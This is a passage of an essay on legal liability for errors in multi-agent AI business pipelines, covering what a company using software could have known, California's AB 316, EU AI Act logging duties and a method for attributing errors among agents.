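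Perhaps no employee read those times. It still seems right to treat the company as having had the means of knowing, because otherwise it could avoid awkward knowledge by letting software read its incoming documents. The standard for reasonable precautions may also be stricter for software than for a human clerk, since comparing two times on every statement would be tedious for a person but is trivial for software. But if the statement had arrived after 40 minutes and the firm had invented the results, nothing the company received would have revealed the fabrication.

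AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, so courts will have to decide what it should have known. The EU's AI Act requires companies that deploy systems it classes as high-risk to monitor them and keep their logs for at least six months. Those logs would help establish what a company could have known. But the high-risk list covers areas such as recruitment and the pricing of life and health insurance, so an ordinary purchasing pipeline would probably fall outside it.

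Logs can also show where an error began. In Barrak's three-agent pipeline, a planner proposed an answer, an executor worked from it and a critic reviewed the result. The method attributes an error to the earliest agent whose mistake no later agent corrected. If the planner is wrong and the other two repeat its answer, the method attributes the error to the planner alone, although they also had the original question and could have corrected the answer.

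The *Kittel* test applies to the agents that this method excuses, the later ones that passed the mistake on. But Barrak also recorded how often each agent repaired an earlier error, and such figures could give "should have known" a measurable meaning. A company whose agent missed a false statement would have to explain why if comparable agents with the same information catch that kind of statement nine times in ten, but would have a good defence if they catch it one time in fifty. The figures would have to come from realistic cases, since Barrak used multiple-choice questions with known answers.

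Tracing errors doesn't help when no agent has made one, as when the vetting agent completes all ten checks and the payments still exceed the €250,000 limit. Any agent blamed for the breach would be blamed only because of where it came in the sequence. But the company could hardly claim that it had no means of knowing about the breach, since it wrote the limit, made all the payments and could have added them up.
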